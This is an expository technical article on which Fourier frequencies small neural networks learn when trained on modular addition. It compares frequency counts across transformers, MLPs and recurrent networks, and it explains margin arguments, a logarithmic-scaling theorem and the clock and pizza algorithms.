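# Which Fourier frequencies networks select for modular addition, and why

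## The task, the network and what a key frequency is

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number p, the modulus. The result, written (a + b) mod p, is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. On a clock, where p = 12, five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Researchers like to train small neural networks on this task because it is simple enough for them to work out how a trained network computes its answers. The networks represent numbers as waves and add them by combining the waves. Each wave can have one of (p−1)/2 frequencies, and networks differ in how many frequencies they use and which ones.

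The whole task fits in a table with one cell for each pair (a, b), which gives p² examples, or 12,769 when p = 113. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, hid a random part of such tables and trained small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to fill in the blanks. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 6 comes after 5.

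The visible cells are the training data and the hidden ones are the test data. In one run on division mod 97, with half of the table visible, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the hidden half took nearly a million. Power and colleagues named this late jump grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, saw it for addition mod 113 with 30% of the table visible. The network fitted its training examples early on, but test accuracy rose to near 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Some later work on frequencies trains on the complete table instead. With no hidden cells, grokking can't occur, and the only question is which solution training arrives at.

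### Frequencies

Put the numbers 0 to p−1 on a circle, with the number t at the point (cos 2πkt/p, sin 2πkt/p). The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers sit in their usual order, as on a clock face. With a larger k, going from t to t + 1 means moving k places along the circle instead of one, so the same numbers fill the same p points in another order. At p = 7:

| Frequency k | Order around the circle, from 0 | Step between neighbours |
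|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2 | 5 |

Ding, Guo and colleagues point out in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) that the step is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k mod p. For example, 2 × 4 = 8, which is 1 mod 7. This makes sense of an early observation by Power and colleagues, who plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and could trace a line through the numbers by adding 8 each time. At their modulus of 97, that would correspond to frequency 12, because 8 × 12 = 96, so each step of 8 lands one place short of a full turn.

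The table stops at 3 because frequency 4 gives the same circle as frequency 3, traversed in the opposite direction. The cosine of 2π·4t/7 equals the cosine of 2π·3t/7 for every t, and the sines differ only in sign, so the order is 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5, which is the last row read backwards. A network can use either sign in its weights just as easily, so k and p−k count as one frequency. Frequency 0 puts every number on the same point, so it can't distinguish them. That leaves (p−1)/2 frequencies, which is 29 at p = 59 and 56 at p = 113. When p is prime, each of these frequencies puts every number on a different point. This can fail when the modulus isn't prime. With p = 12 and k = 2, for example, t and t + 6 land on the same point, and that circle alone can't separate them.

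To find these waves in a trained network, researchers use the discrete Fourier transform. Take one neuron's weights for the p numbers, w(0) to w(p−1). Any such list is a constant plus a sum of waves:

$$w(t) = c_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{p} + \varphi_k\right)$$

The transform recovers the height α and the phase φ (the horizontal shift) of each wave by computing

$$\hat{w}(k) = \sum_{t=0}^{p-1} w(t)\, e^{-2\pi i k t/p}$$

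The coefficient of frequency k is a complex number of size pα/2, where α is the height, and its angle is the phase. One constant and (p−1)/2 pairs of height and phase make p numbers, the same as in the original list, so the transform loses no information. The signal of frequency k is the squared size of its coefficient. If each number has a vector of d entries instead of a single weight, the signal is the sum of the squared sizes over all d entries.

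Random starting weights contain every frequency at roughly similar strength. After training, many networks have a large signal at a few frequencies and almost none at the others. A key frequency is one that the trained network relies on. A large signal is good evidence that a frequency is key, but deleting the frequency and measuring how much worse the network does is a more convincing test. Nanda and colleagues deleted each frequency in turn from their network's output. Deleting a key frequency raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) considerably, while deleting any other did no harm.

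### How waves add numbers

The output of the network is a list of p scores called logits, one for each candidate answer c, and the highest is the prediction. Nanda and colleagues worked out how their transformer produces them. Write ω for 2πk/p. The first layer supplies the sines and cosines of ωa and ωb. The middle layers multiply these together, following the school identity

$$\cos \omega(a+b) = \cos \omega a \cos \omega b - \sin \omega a \sin \omega b$$

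and its partner for the sine. The output weights then combine the results with cos ωc and sin ωc in the same way, which gives cos ω(a+b−c). In terms of the circle, this is a turn by a, a further turn by b and a turn back by c. The cosine equals 1 if that ends where it began. The network does this for each key frequency and adds up:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k \in K} A_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k (a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

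where K is the set of key frequencies and the A's are positive weights. The formula accounted for 95% of the variance in their network's logits. When they replaced the real logits with the formula, test loss went down, so the missing 5% looks more like leftover noise than like part of the method.

At c = a + b (mod p), every cosine in the sum is 1, so the sum reaches its maximum. In theory, one frequency is enough, because for a prime p and any single k from 1 to p−1, the cosine peaks only at the right answer. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) starts from this identity.

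A single wave separates the right answer from the wrong ones by only a small margin, which is the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong logit. At p = 7, a wave of height 1 gives the right answer 1 and the best wrong answer cos(2π/7) = 0.62, for a margin of 0.38. At p = 113, the margin shrinks to about 0.0015 for any frequency, because every frequency produces the same 113 values in a different order. Adding a second wave widens the margin because different wrong answers score close to 1 on it. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 on frequency 14 but −0.990 on frequency 35.

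### Two network designs

Nearly everything known about frequency selection comes from two designs, and they differ in where the waves live.

The first kind of network has a learned embedding, a table that gives each number a vector, and the rest of the network receives the numbers only as these vectors. Ding and colleagues use p = 59 and vectors of 128 entries. They join the vectors for a and b end to end and feed them to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers in which each neuron applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Their MLP has two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and they train the network on 80% of the pairs (a, b). The transformer of Nanda and colleagues also uses vectors of 128 entries, followed by an attention layer, which combines information from the two numbers, and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. In both networks, if a frequency fades from the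 embedding, no later neuron receives it.

The second design has no shared table. A one-hot input consists of p entries, all zero except the one for the given number, so each neuron has its own private weight for every number. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, study a two-layer network of this kind, in which neuron m has input weights θ and output weights ξ:

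$$\text{logit}(c) = \sum_{m} \xi_m(c)\, \sigma\big(\theta_m(a) + \theta_m(b)\big)$$

Here σ is the nonlinear function. It is usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, in experiments and the square, which is easier to handle, in proofs. Morwani and colleagues also use squares, but give each neuron separate weights for a and b. After training, each neuron's input and output weights form clean waves of the same frequency, and the output phase is twice the input phase. A neuron's phase misalignment is the distance between its output phase and twice its input phase, measured around the circle.

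The doubling has a simple algebraic reason. If the input phase is φ, the output phase is 2φ and σ is the square, then one neuron contributes to the logit an amount proportional to

$$\cos^2\left(\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big[\cos \omega(a+b-c) + 2\cos(\omega c + 2\varphi) + \cos\big(\omega(a+b+c) + 4\varphi\big)\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the same cosine as in the transformer. Because the phase is doubled, φ drops out of this term, so neurons with different phases all favour the same answer. The other two terms are noise that still depends on φ, and they cancel when several neurons share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly around the circle. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) shows that five evenly spaced neurons are enough for exact cancellation with squares. The factor in front doesn't depend on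 c, so it can't change which candidate scores highest within a frequency, but for some pairs (a, b) it is close to zero and that frequency contributes almost nothing.

Each frequency needs a group of neurons, so a network's width limits how many frequencies it can use. At five neurons per group, the 24-neuron network that Pearce and colleagues trained at p = 67 has room for about four complete groups, while a 512-neuron network has room for a hundred.

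The designs overlap somewhat. Pearce and colleagues write their network with one-hot inputs, but found that it did not generalize until they split at least one of its two weight matrices into a product of two, which reintroduces something like an embedding. He and colleagues got a two-layer network to grok at p = 23, with 512 neurons and three quarters of the table visible, so the difficulty Pearce and colleagues had may be specific to their smaller network or its settings. Training conditions also tend to differ between designs. Ding and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues hide part of the table and use strong weight decay, while He and colleagues use the complete table in their main experiments. Any of these differences in design or training could explain why two papers find different numbers of frequencies.

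### Training

Training starts from random weights and repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Weight decay also pulls the weights towards zero, usually by shrinking each one at every step by a fixed fraction, equal to the step size times the decay setting. That fraction is 0.1% for Nanda and colleagues, so a weight with no effect on the loss falls to about 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. For Ding and colleagues it is 0.5%, and such a weight falls below 1% in the same time. It is less clear whether grokking needs weight decay. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without it or some other restraint on the weights, but Power and colleagues' million-step run had no weight decay.

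In the network with quadratic activations, doubling every weight multiplies every logit and the margin by eight, so a large margin means little by itself. Morwani and colleagues therefore fix the total size of the weights and ask which network has the largest margin on its worst example. The answer describes the best solutions under a vanishingly weak penalty on weight size, but not how training reaches them.

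To get an equation for how each frequency grows from its random starting value, theorists use gradient flow, which treats training as continuous motion down the loss. The weights follow dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where θ now stands for all the weights together and L for the loss. Real training takes finite steps, often with an optimizer that rescales them, so results about gradient flow describe an idealized version of the experiment.

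The idea that a network's starting weights determine which parts of it succeed predates this work. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a large, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork which, trained alone from its original starting weights, matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. These "winning tickets" did worse when given fresh random weights, so their success depended on their starting values as well as their pattern of connections. Ding and colleagues and He and colleagues both apply this idea to frequencies, treating each frequency as a ticket. A Fourier transform of the starting weights reveals all the tickets without any pruning.

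At p = 113 that list has 56 entries, and the transformer trained by Nanda and colleagues ended up using five of them. The 512-neuron network trained by He and colleagues ended up using all 11 frequencies available at p = 23. Both networks add correctly, so why does one use only five of its available frequencies while the other uses all of them?

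## How many frequencies trained networks use

Some of the gap between five frequencies and eleven could come from differences in counting method. The Fourier transform of a trained weight matrix rarely contains exact zeros, so the count depends on which matrix one examines and how small a component one ignores. One can instead delete frequencies from a trained network and measure the effect, which avoids a threshold on component size but requires deciding how much performance must drop for a frequency to count as key.

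### Counting from the weights

Nanda and colleagues found that six of the 56 frequencies had a signal well above the rest in the embedding of their main transformer. Only five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) had a sizeable signal in the neuron-logit map, the 113 × 512 matrix that gives each neuron's effect on each logit. The later layers make little use of the sixth frequency.

The count of five is well supported for this network. Each frequency takes up two directions in the neuron-logit map, one for its cosine and one for its sine. A map rebuilt from only the ten directions of these five frequencies differs from the real one by less than 0.55% of its size. The neuron-logit map is also a better place to count frequencies than the embedding, which shows which waves the later layers receive but not which of them affect the answer.

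In other networks, the number of frequencies can depend on the cut-off. For their remaining runs, Nanda and colleagues took the frequencies whose coefficients in the neuron-logit map were "nontrivial", without a numerical cut-off. One of these runs has key frequencies 40, 44 and 53, but in the logits the wave at 40 is 25–30% as high as the wave at 44. Signal is squared height, so frequency 40 has 6–9% of the signal of frequency 44. This network therefore has two frequencies if the cut-off is 10% of the largest signal, and three if it is 5%.

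An effective number avoids the cut-off. If s is the signal of each frequency, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k s_k\right)^2}{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

The effective number of frequencies equals n when n frequencies have the same signal and the others have none, and a weak frequency adds only a little to it. The wave heights that Nanda and colleagues report give an effective number of about 4.3 for the main network and just under 2 for the one with frequencies 40, 44 and 53.

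In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to neurons instead of frequencies, using the size of each neuron's outgoing weights. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons at p = 31. Under ordinary training, the first hidden layer had an effective count of about 154 neurons. When they rescaled the gradients to the same size for every neuron, the count rose to about 254, but the network still added numbers by combining waves. Having many active neurons is therefore not evidence of many frequencies. The transformer at p = 113 has 433 neurons for which a single key frequency explains more than 85% of the variance, and these neurons share five frequencies.

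ReLU causes a different problem because it distorts waves, which adds multiples of their original frequency. After starting each neuron of a ReLU network with a single frequency k, He and colleagues found small values at 3k and 5k in its input weights after training, and at 2k and 3k in its output weights. The effect can be larger. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports weights shaped like square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, in ReLU networks at seven moduli from 61 to 149. A perfect square wave of frequency k also contains components at 3k and 5k, with a third and a fifth of the height of the component at k, or 11% and 4% of its power. A cut-off low enough to include frequency 40 in the transformer above would therefore also count a square wave's 3k component as a separate frequency.

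In the main transformer, frequency 42 could be a by-product of frequency 14, since 42 is three times 14. But this is probably a coincidence, because a by-product should be weaker than its source, and the wave at 42 has about 1.5 times the amplitude of the wave at 14 in the logits.

The count also depends on when in training it is made. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, the embedding and the neuron-logit map became much sparser between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). By then the network could already add with waves, and weight decay was removing the remains of its memorized answers. Similarly, in a run by He and colleagues with a quarter of the addition table hidden, most neurons already had a dominant frequency when the network had just memorized its training data, but they also had noise at many others. A count from the weights at that point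 would probably be too high.

### Counting by deletion

Nanda and colleagues also tested their five frequencies by removing Fourier components from the logits. Each logit is a function of a and b, so it fills a 113 × 113 table. They took the two-dimensional Fourier transform of that table, set some coefficients to zero and transformed back. Keeping only the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $7.2 \times 10^{-8}$. When they instead removed the ten key directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

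They trained four more networks with the same settings and different seeds. Each had three or four key frequencies, and deletion gave the same pattern:

| Seed | Key frequencies | Test loss | Loss without the key frequencies | Loss with only the key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.10 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
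| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

These numbers show that the listed frequencies are sufficient and that the network needs at least some of them, but not that it needs every one. Testing that requires deleting the frequencies one at a time. Nanda and colleagues did this in their main network, and the loss rose each time.

However, loss can rise without making any answers wrong. The main network's loss is so low that it could grow a thousandfold, to about 0.0002, with every prediction still correct. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) measured accuracy instead. It studied a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each. The network had a state of 256 numbers, trained on 30% of the pairs at p = 113, and ended up with six frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54.

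The count of six is as solid as the five in the transformer. The same six frequencies dominate the embedding, the states and the output weights, although nothing in the design forces the embedding and the output weights to match. The output weights also need exactly 12 directions for full accuracy, two per frequency. Rangamani then removed frequencies from the output weights, first one at a time and then cumulatively:

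| Frequency removed | Accuracy without this frequency only | Accuracy without this one and all those above it |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% |
| 15 | 100% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.885% |

Removing all six frequencies reduces this network's accuracy to chance (1 in 113), but a test that deletes one frequency at a time and measures accuracy would wrongly conclude that the network has no key frequencies. The frequencies are redundant. Four of them were enough for 100% accuracy, and with only 6, 15 and 20 left the network still got most answers right. Rangamani reports only one order of removal, so a different three might have done better or worse.

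The effect of deleting a frequency also depends on the layer. In the recurrent network's output weights, each pair of directions belongs to one frequency, so a frequency can be removed without affecting the others. In the earlier layers the directions mix frequencies, and Rangamani found that removing one frequency there weakened others too. A drop in accuracy after deleting a frequency from an early layer could therefore overstate how much the network relies on it.

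### Counts in other networks

Nanda and colleagues repeated their count for many variants of the transformer. Networks trained on 40% to 90% of the pairs had between two and five key frequencies. Transformers with two layers had three to five, networks at p = 53 had three or four, and networks at p = 109 had four or five. The frequencies themselves changed nearly every time.

The lowest count, two, is doubtful. It comes from the network trained on 80% of the pairs, whose key frequencies, 38 and 41, explain only 64% of the variance in its logits, while those of the other networks trained with weight decay explain at least 84%. This network was over 99.95% accurate on the test data, so something besides the pure waves at 38 and 41 makes up a large part of its output. The remainder could be weaker frequencies that fell below the cut-off or distorted versions of the two waves.

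The highest counts come from networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. The networks had eight or nine key frequencies when each neuron had a 20% chance of being switched off, and five to seven when the chance was 50%. These counts are less certain because the embeddings of the dropout networks were not sparse, and in the 20% networks the key frequencies explained less than 75% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues suggest that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation, and that these networks may also have needed more training.

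A comparison of architectures measured concentration instead of counting. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer and two four-layer MLPs at p = 97 on 20% of the pairs. One MLP used ReLU and the other used GELU, a smoothed version of it. They took the embedding of each network and calculated what share of the total signal the five strongest frequencies hold:

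| Network | Five strongest frequencies | Share of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0, 16, 29, 32, 34 | 98.5% |
| MLP with GELU | 6, 12, 21, 37, 46 | 74.7% |
| MLP with ReLU | 6, 7, 11, 16, 21 | 75.6% |

All three networks concentrate their signal far more than an even spread, which would put about 10% in any five of the 49 components (48 frequencies and the constant). But the measure sets the number at five, so it doesn't show how many frequencies each network uses. The transformer's list includes 0, which is only the constant, so the transformer has at most four strong frequencies. For the MLPs, the remaining quarter of the signal could be spread faintly over dozens of frequencies or concentrated in one or two more that the network relies on. The share alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and an embedding can contain a frequency that the later layers ignore.

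Each row is also a single run with seed 0. Manir and Rupa take the two frequencies that the MLPs share, 6 and 21, as a sign of a common solution. Two random sets of five frequencies out of 48 would share at least two about 8% of the time, so the overlap is weak evidence. The MLPs may also have started from the same random embedding, because they had the same seed and width.

They attribute the transformer's higher concentration to attention promoting sparsity. That may be right, but the networks also had different optimizers and amounts of weight decay. The transformer's settings shrink unused weights by 0.5% per step, more than ten times as fast as the MLPs' settings. Stronger decay could remove the weak frequencies even if attention has no effect. Separating the two explanations would require training an MLP with the transformer's optimizer settings, using several seeds.

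Abbott and Machta report in *Sparse spectra in learned representations of symmetries* that much simpler networks also use only a sparse subset of the possible frequencies. Ding and colleagues' MLPs at p = 59, which are simpler than a transformer, typically keep three to five frequencies.

The clearest exception is the two-layer ReLU network that He and colleagues trained at p = 23. They assigned each neuron to its dominant frequency, and all 11 frequencies had neurons. This method could overstate the count if some frequencies had only a few weak neurons, but the waves had nearly the same amplitude in every neuron, so no small group of neurons dominates the output. The frequency multiples that ReLU produces can't explain the result either, because each frequency is dominant in some neurons, not just a weak component in the weights of others.

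*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same result for a similar two-layer network with 1,024 neurons, trained on every input pair for a task equivalent to addition mod 15. All seven frequencies appeared, each in roughly the same number of neurons.

The next table lists the main networks, but their weight decay settings aren't directly comparable across optimizers. AdamW shrinks every weight by the same fraction per step. Adam adds the decay to the gradient, and Sager and colleagues note that it then rescales both together, so the decay acts more strongly on weights with small gradients. The recurrent network's tiny weight decay setting may therefore have had a considerable effect.

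| Network | p (frequencies available) | Width | Pairs used for training | Weight decay | Frequencies used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, Nanda and colleagues | 113 (56) | embedding 128, 512 neurons | 30% | 1.0 (AdamW) | 5; 3 or 4 with other seeds |
| Same, more data | 113 (56) | same | 40–90% | 1.0 (AdamW) | 2 to 5 |
| Same, smaller modulus | 53 (26) | same | 30% | 5.0 (AdamW) | 3 or 4 |
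| Same, with dropout | 113 (56) | same | 30% | none | 5 to 9 |
| Recurrent network, Rangamani | 113 (56) | state 256 | 30%; up to 70% in other runs | 0.00005 (Adam) | 6; 6 to 8 in other runs |
| One-layer transformer, Manir and Rupa | 97 (48) | embedding 512, 2,048 neurons | 20% | 5.0 (AdamW) | 4 and a constant hold 98.5% of the signal |
| Four-layer MLPs, Manir and Rupa | 97 (48) | 512 | 20% | 0.001 (SGD, plain gradient descent with momentum) | 5 hold about 75% of the signal |
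| MLP with learned embedding, Ding and colleagues | 59 (29) | embedding 128, two layers of 100 neurons | 80% | 0.5% per step | 3 to 5 |
| Two-layer network with one-hot inputs, He and colleagues | 23 (11) | 512 neurons | 100% | no value given for this run | 11 |

The last row differs from the others in several ways at once. The small modulus is an obvious possible explanation for its frequency count, because only 11 frequencies are available at p = 23, not many more than the eight or nine that some networks use at p = 113. He et al. say that their findings don't depend on p as long as the network is wide enough, but they give a count only for p = 23.

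Width can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer at p = 113 also has 512 neurons. If each neuron's frequency were drawn at random from the 56, independently of the others, the chance that even one frequency would have no neuron would be only about 0.6%. In fact, 51 of the 56 frequencies dropped out, so the neurons' frequencies can't have been independent. Training on only some of the pairs doesn't look decisive either. The transformer trained on 90% of them still had just four key frequencies, although that is one run and no transformer in the table trained on every pair. The remaining candidates are the learned embedding, which every network in the table with a small set of frequencies has and the network with all 11 lacks, and possibly weight decay.

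## How many frequencies the task needs

At a prime modulus p, one frequency is enough to get every answer right, but a wave of height 1 puts the right answer's logit only 1 − cos(2π/p) above its closest rival's, or about 0.0015 at p = 113. A higher wave widens this margin proportionally. Networks turn logits into probabilities by exponentiating them, so a margin of 10 makes the right answer about 22,000 times as likely as its closest rival. At p = 113, a single wave needs a height of about 6,500 to reach that margin. Weight decay works against weights that large, and several frequencies together can reach the same margin with much lower waves.

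### Margins from several frequencies

The table below gives values calculated for p = 113 and waves of height 1. It starts with frequency 14, one of the five key frequencies in the main transformer of Nanda and colleagues, then adds the other four in numerical order and ends with all 56 frequencies.

| Frequencies | Closest wrong answer | Sum of cosines there | Margin | Margin per frequency | Wave height for a margin of 10 |
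|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 away | 0.998 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 6,500 |
| 14, 35 | 16 away | 1.955 | 0.045 | 0.022 | 220 |
| 14, 35, 41 | 55 away | 2.329 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 15 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 | 16 away | 3.241 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 13 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 16 away | 2.590 | 2.41 | 0.48 | 4.1 |
| all 56 | all tie | −0.5 | 56.5 | 1.01 | 0.18 |

Going from one frequency to five cuts the necessary height by a factor of more than 1,500. How much each frequency contributes depends on the others. An answer that is off by 16 lies only 2 places from the right one on the circle for frequency 14, 5 places away for frequency 35 and 6 for frequency 42. Because frequency 42 is three times 14, it poorly separates many of the same wrong answers from the right one, and adding it barely widens the margin. Adding frequency 52, which puts the same answer 41 places away, where the cosine is −0.65, triples the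 margin. The transformer's waves have unequal heights, so its margins differ from these.

With all 56 frequencies, every wrong answer scores −1/2. The cosines for k = 0 to 112 add up to zero at any wrong answer, the k = 0 term is 1, and the other 112 terms form 56 equal pairs. No other choice of equal waves gives a larger margin per frequency. Each wave averages −1/112 over the wrong answers, so at least one wrong answer must score −1/112 or higher per frequency, which limits the margin to 113/112, or about 1.01, per frequency. This fits the proof by Morwani and colleagues that the largest margin uses every frequency. Five frequencies already reach almost half of the limit.

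### Why the number grows with the logarithm of p

A rough calculation shows why so few frequencies are enough. Suppose a frequency fails to separate a wrong answer from the right one if the two lie within a tenth of a turn of each other on its circle. About one in five frequencies then fails for a given wrong answer, so the chance that five randomly chosen frequencies all fail is about 1 in 3,125. There are 112 wrong answers at p = 113, but two that are equally far from the right answer on either side always score the same, which leaves 56 cases. The chance that all five frequencies fail in any of these cases is therefore under 2%. A modulus five times as large has five times as many wrong answers, and one extra frequency makes up for that, so the number of frequencies needed for a decent margin grows like the logarithm of p.

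McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that every neuron has a single frequency, that all frequencies contribute waves of equal height, and that the m frequencies are a uniformly random choice. Let δ be the desired margin per frequency and ρ the desired probability of getting it, both between 0 and 1. If

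$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

then the total margin exceeds δm with probability at least ρ. For ρ = 1/2 and δ = π/e³, which is about 0.156, the right-hand side simplifies to ln p, or 4.7 at p = 113. Five random frequencies should therefore have at least an even chance of a margin above 0.78. The transformer's five have 2.41.

McCracken and colleagues note that ln p is about 4.5 at moduli 89 and 91, which agrees with the number of frequencies in their networks for those moduli. I would not give that agreement much weight, since it depends on the choice of δ.

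With δ = 0.05 the threshold falls to 3.0, and with δ = 0.3 it rises to 7.0. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that the choice matters and that it isn't clear which values suit real networks. The theorem therefore indicates how the number of frequencies grows with p, but it can't predict five rather than three or seven.

The theorem's proof is also not fully rigorous, and its appendix calls the argument a heuristic. The proof replaces each cosine with 1 − x²/2, which is always slightly too low for a wrong answer, so it overstates the margin. In the example with five frequencies, the true margin could be about 12% smaller than 0.78. A later approximation is conservative and has a much larger effect. Without it, the same calculation gives five random frequencies about a 91% chance instead of an even one.

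The theorem shows that a logarithmic number of frequencies is enough, but not that it is necessary. A classical result of Dirichlet on approximating several numbers at once implies that, for any m frequencies, some wrong answer lies within (p−1)^(−1/m) of a turn from the right one on all m circles. With two frequencies at p = 113, that distance is less than a tenth of a turn, so no pair can have a margin above 0.17 per frequency. To keep this limit on the margin from shrinking as p grows, m has to grow with the logarithm of p.

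### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues see the logarithm as a sign of a more general algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem applies to a modulus that splits into factors with no common divisor, such as 91 = 7 × 13. The numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 (3, 10, 17, 24 and so on) form a coset, and those that leave remainder 10 when divided by 13 form another. Only one number below 91, the number 10, belongs to both. A modulus p has at most about log₂ p such factors, so a few cosets are always enough to identify a number.

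A wave can pick out an exact coset if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. At modulus 66, frequency 11 puts numbers that are 6 apart on the same point of the circle. At modulus 67, which is prime, it puts them on neighbouring points, so the numbers c, c ± 6, c ± 12, ... form a run of neighbours called an approximate coset. A ReLU neuron that follows a single wave is active on such a run and outputs zero elsewhere. Each frequency raises the logits of an approximate coset around the right answer, and the summed logits are highest for the number that all of these sets share.

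This analogy for the sum of cosines is useful but inexact, because a wave only lowers the scores of wrong answers, whereas an exact coset rules them out completely. That is why the margin matters. The evidence that networks tend to learn exact cosets is mixed. McCracken and colleagues found that networks selected frequencies with exact cosets more often at modulus 66. But over 100,000 seeds at modulus 91, all frequencies were about equally common, as they were at the prime modulus 89.

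### Counts and margins in trained networks

The assumption that each neuron has a single frequency holds up fairly well. McCracken and colleagues replaced the input of each first-layer neuron with the best-fitting wave, and the inputs of later neurons with sums of such waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% across much of a large grid of learning rates and weight decays. In transformers, the later layers also needed waves in a + b.

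They then counted frequencies in MLPs at moduli from 3 to 4,999 and in transformers at moduli up to 4,013. A logarithmic curve fits the counts closely. However, they changed the training settings along with the modulus. For the MLPs, weight decay at the largest modulus was 10,000 times weaker than at the smallest, and the number of neurons grew in proportion to the modulus. Some of the growth in the number of frequencies could come from the changes in settings.

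McCracken and colleagues rarely found networks with a single frequency, and only at the edge of the range of settings they tried. These networks had an average margin of 2.82, and networks with more frequencies had larger margins. Networks also tended to avoid closely related frequencies. At modulus 91, networks with frequency 2 were less likely to also have frequency 1 or 4. This makes sense because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one frequency's circle is also fairly close to it on the circle of twice that frequency. At p = 113, a frequency and its double have a combined margin of only 0.008.

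Another of their experiments addresses why some networks use five frequencies and others use all of them. They trained MLPs with one-hot inputs and MLPs with a learned embedding at moduli 59 to 66, all with 1,024 neurons per layer, 90% of the pairs as training data, and the same learning rate and weight penalty. With one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, the networks learned all the frequencies, which number about half the modulus. Adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduced the number learned. Different weight decay settings therefore can't fully explain the gap, although weight decay may still act differently on an embedding.

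McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the number drops. The margin can't explain the drop, because a larger set of frequencies can have a larger margin. It helps explain why networks use several frequencies, but not why they stop at five. Depth is a further complication, because deeper networks had fewer frequencies but also lower loss and better margins.

### Pairs that one frequency can't handle

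There is another reason to use several frequencies. The formula for the one-hot network has a factor that depends on a − b and almost vanishes for some pairs. A similar factor appears when a network adds the embedding vectors for a and b. On the circle of frequency k, with ω = 2πk/p, adding the two points gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega a+\cos\omega b\\ \sin\omega a+\sin\omega b\end{pmatrix}=2\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\\ \sin\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

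The vector on the right contains the information about a + b, and the factor in front sets its length. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the factor is zero and the information is lost. On a clock face, 1 and 7 cancel out, and so do 2 and 8, although the first pair adds to 8 and the second to 10.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found this weakness in a transformer at p = 59 whose attention layer gave both inputs constant, equal weight. They kept one circle of the embedding at a time and compared the resulting logits with the formula

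$$\left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

The formula explained about 99% of the variance on each of the three main circles, compared with 75% without its first factor. They call this method the pizza, because the midpoints of the pairs fill a disc and each answer corresponds to two opposite slices. They use "the clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues described, which has no such factor. A transformer with ordinary learned attention seemed to use the clock, since its accuracy with one circle didn't vary with a − b.

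At an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, so the factor never reaches zero, but at p = 59 it falls as low as 0.027. A perfectly precise network could still find the right answer from such a weak signal, but small errors can easily outweigh it. With only one circle, the constant-attention transformer got 32.8% of the pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. With the six strongest directions of the embedding, which contain three circles, it got 91.4% right. The transformer with learned attention got every pair right under the same restriction.

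The extra circles help because each frequency is weak for different pairs. The three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Frequency 17 is weakest when a and b differ by 26, where its factor is 0.027. At that difference, the factor is 0.53 for frequency 3 and 0.34 for frequency 44. By the same arithmetic, the three factors never add up to less than 0.90.

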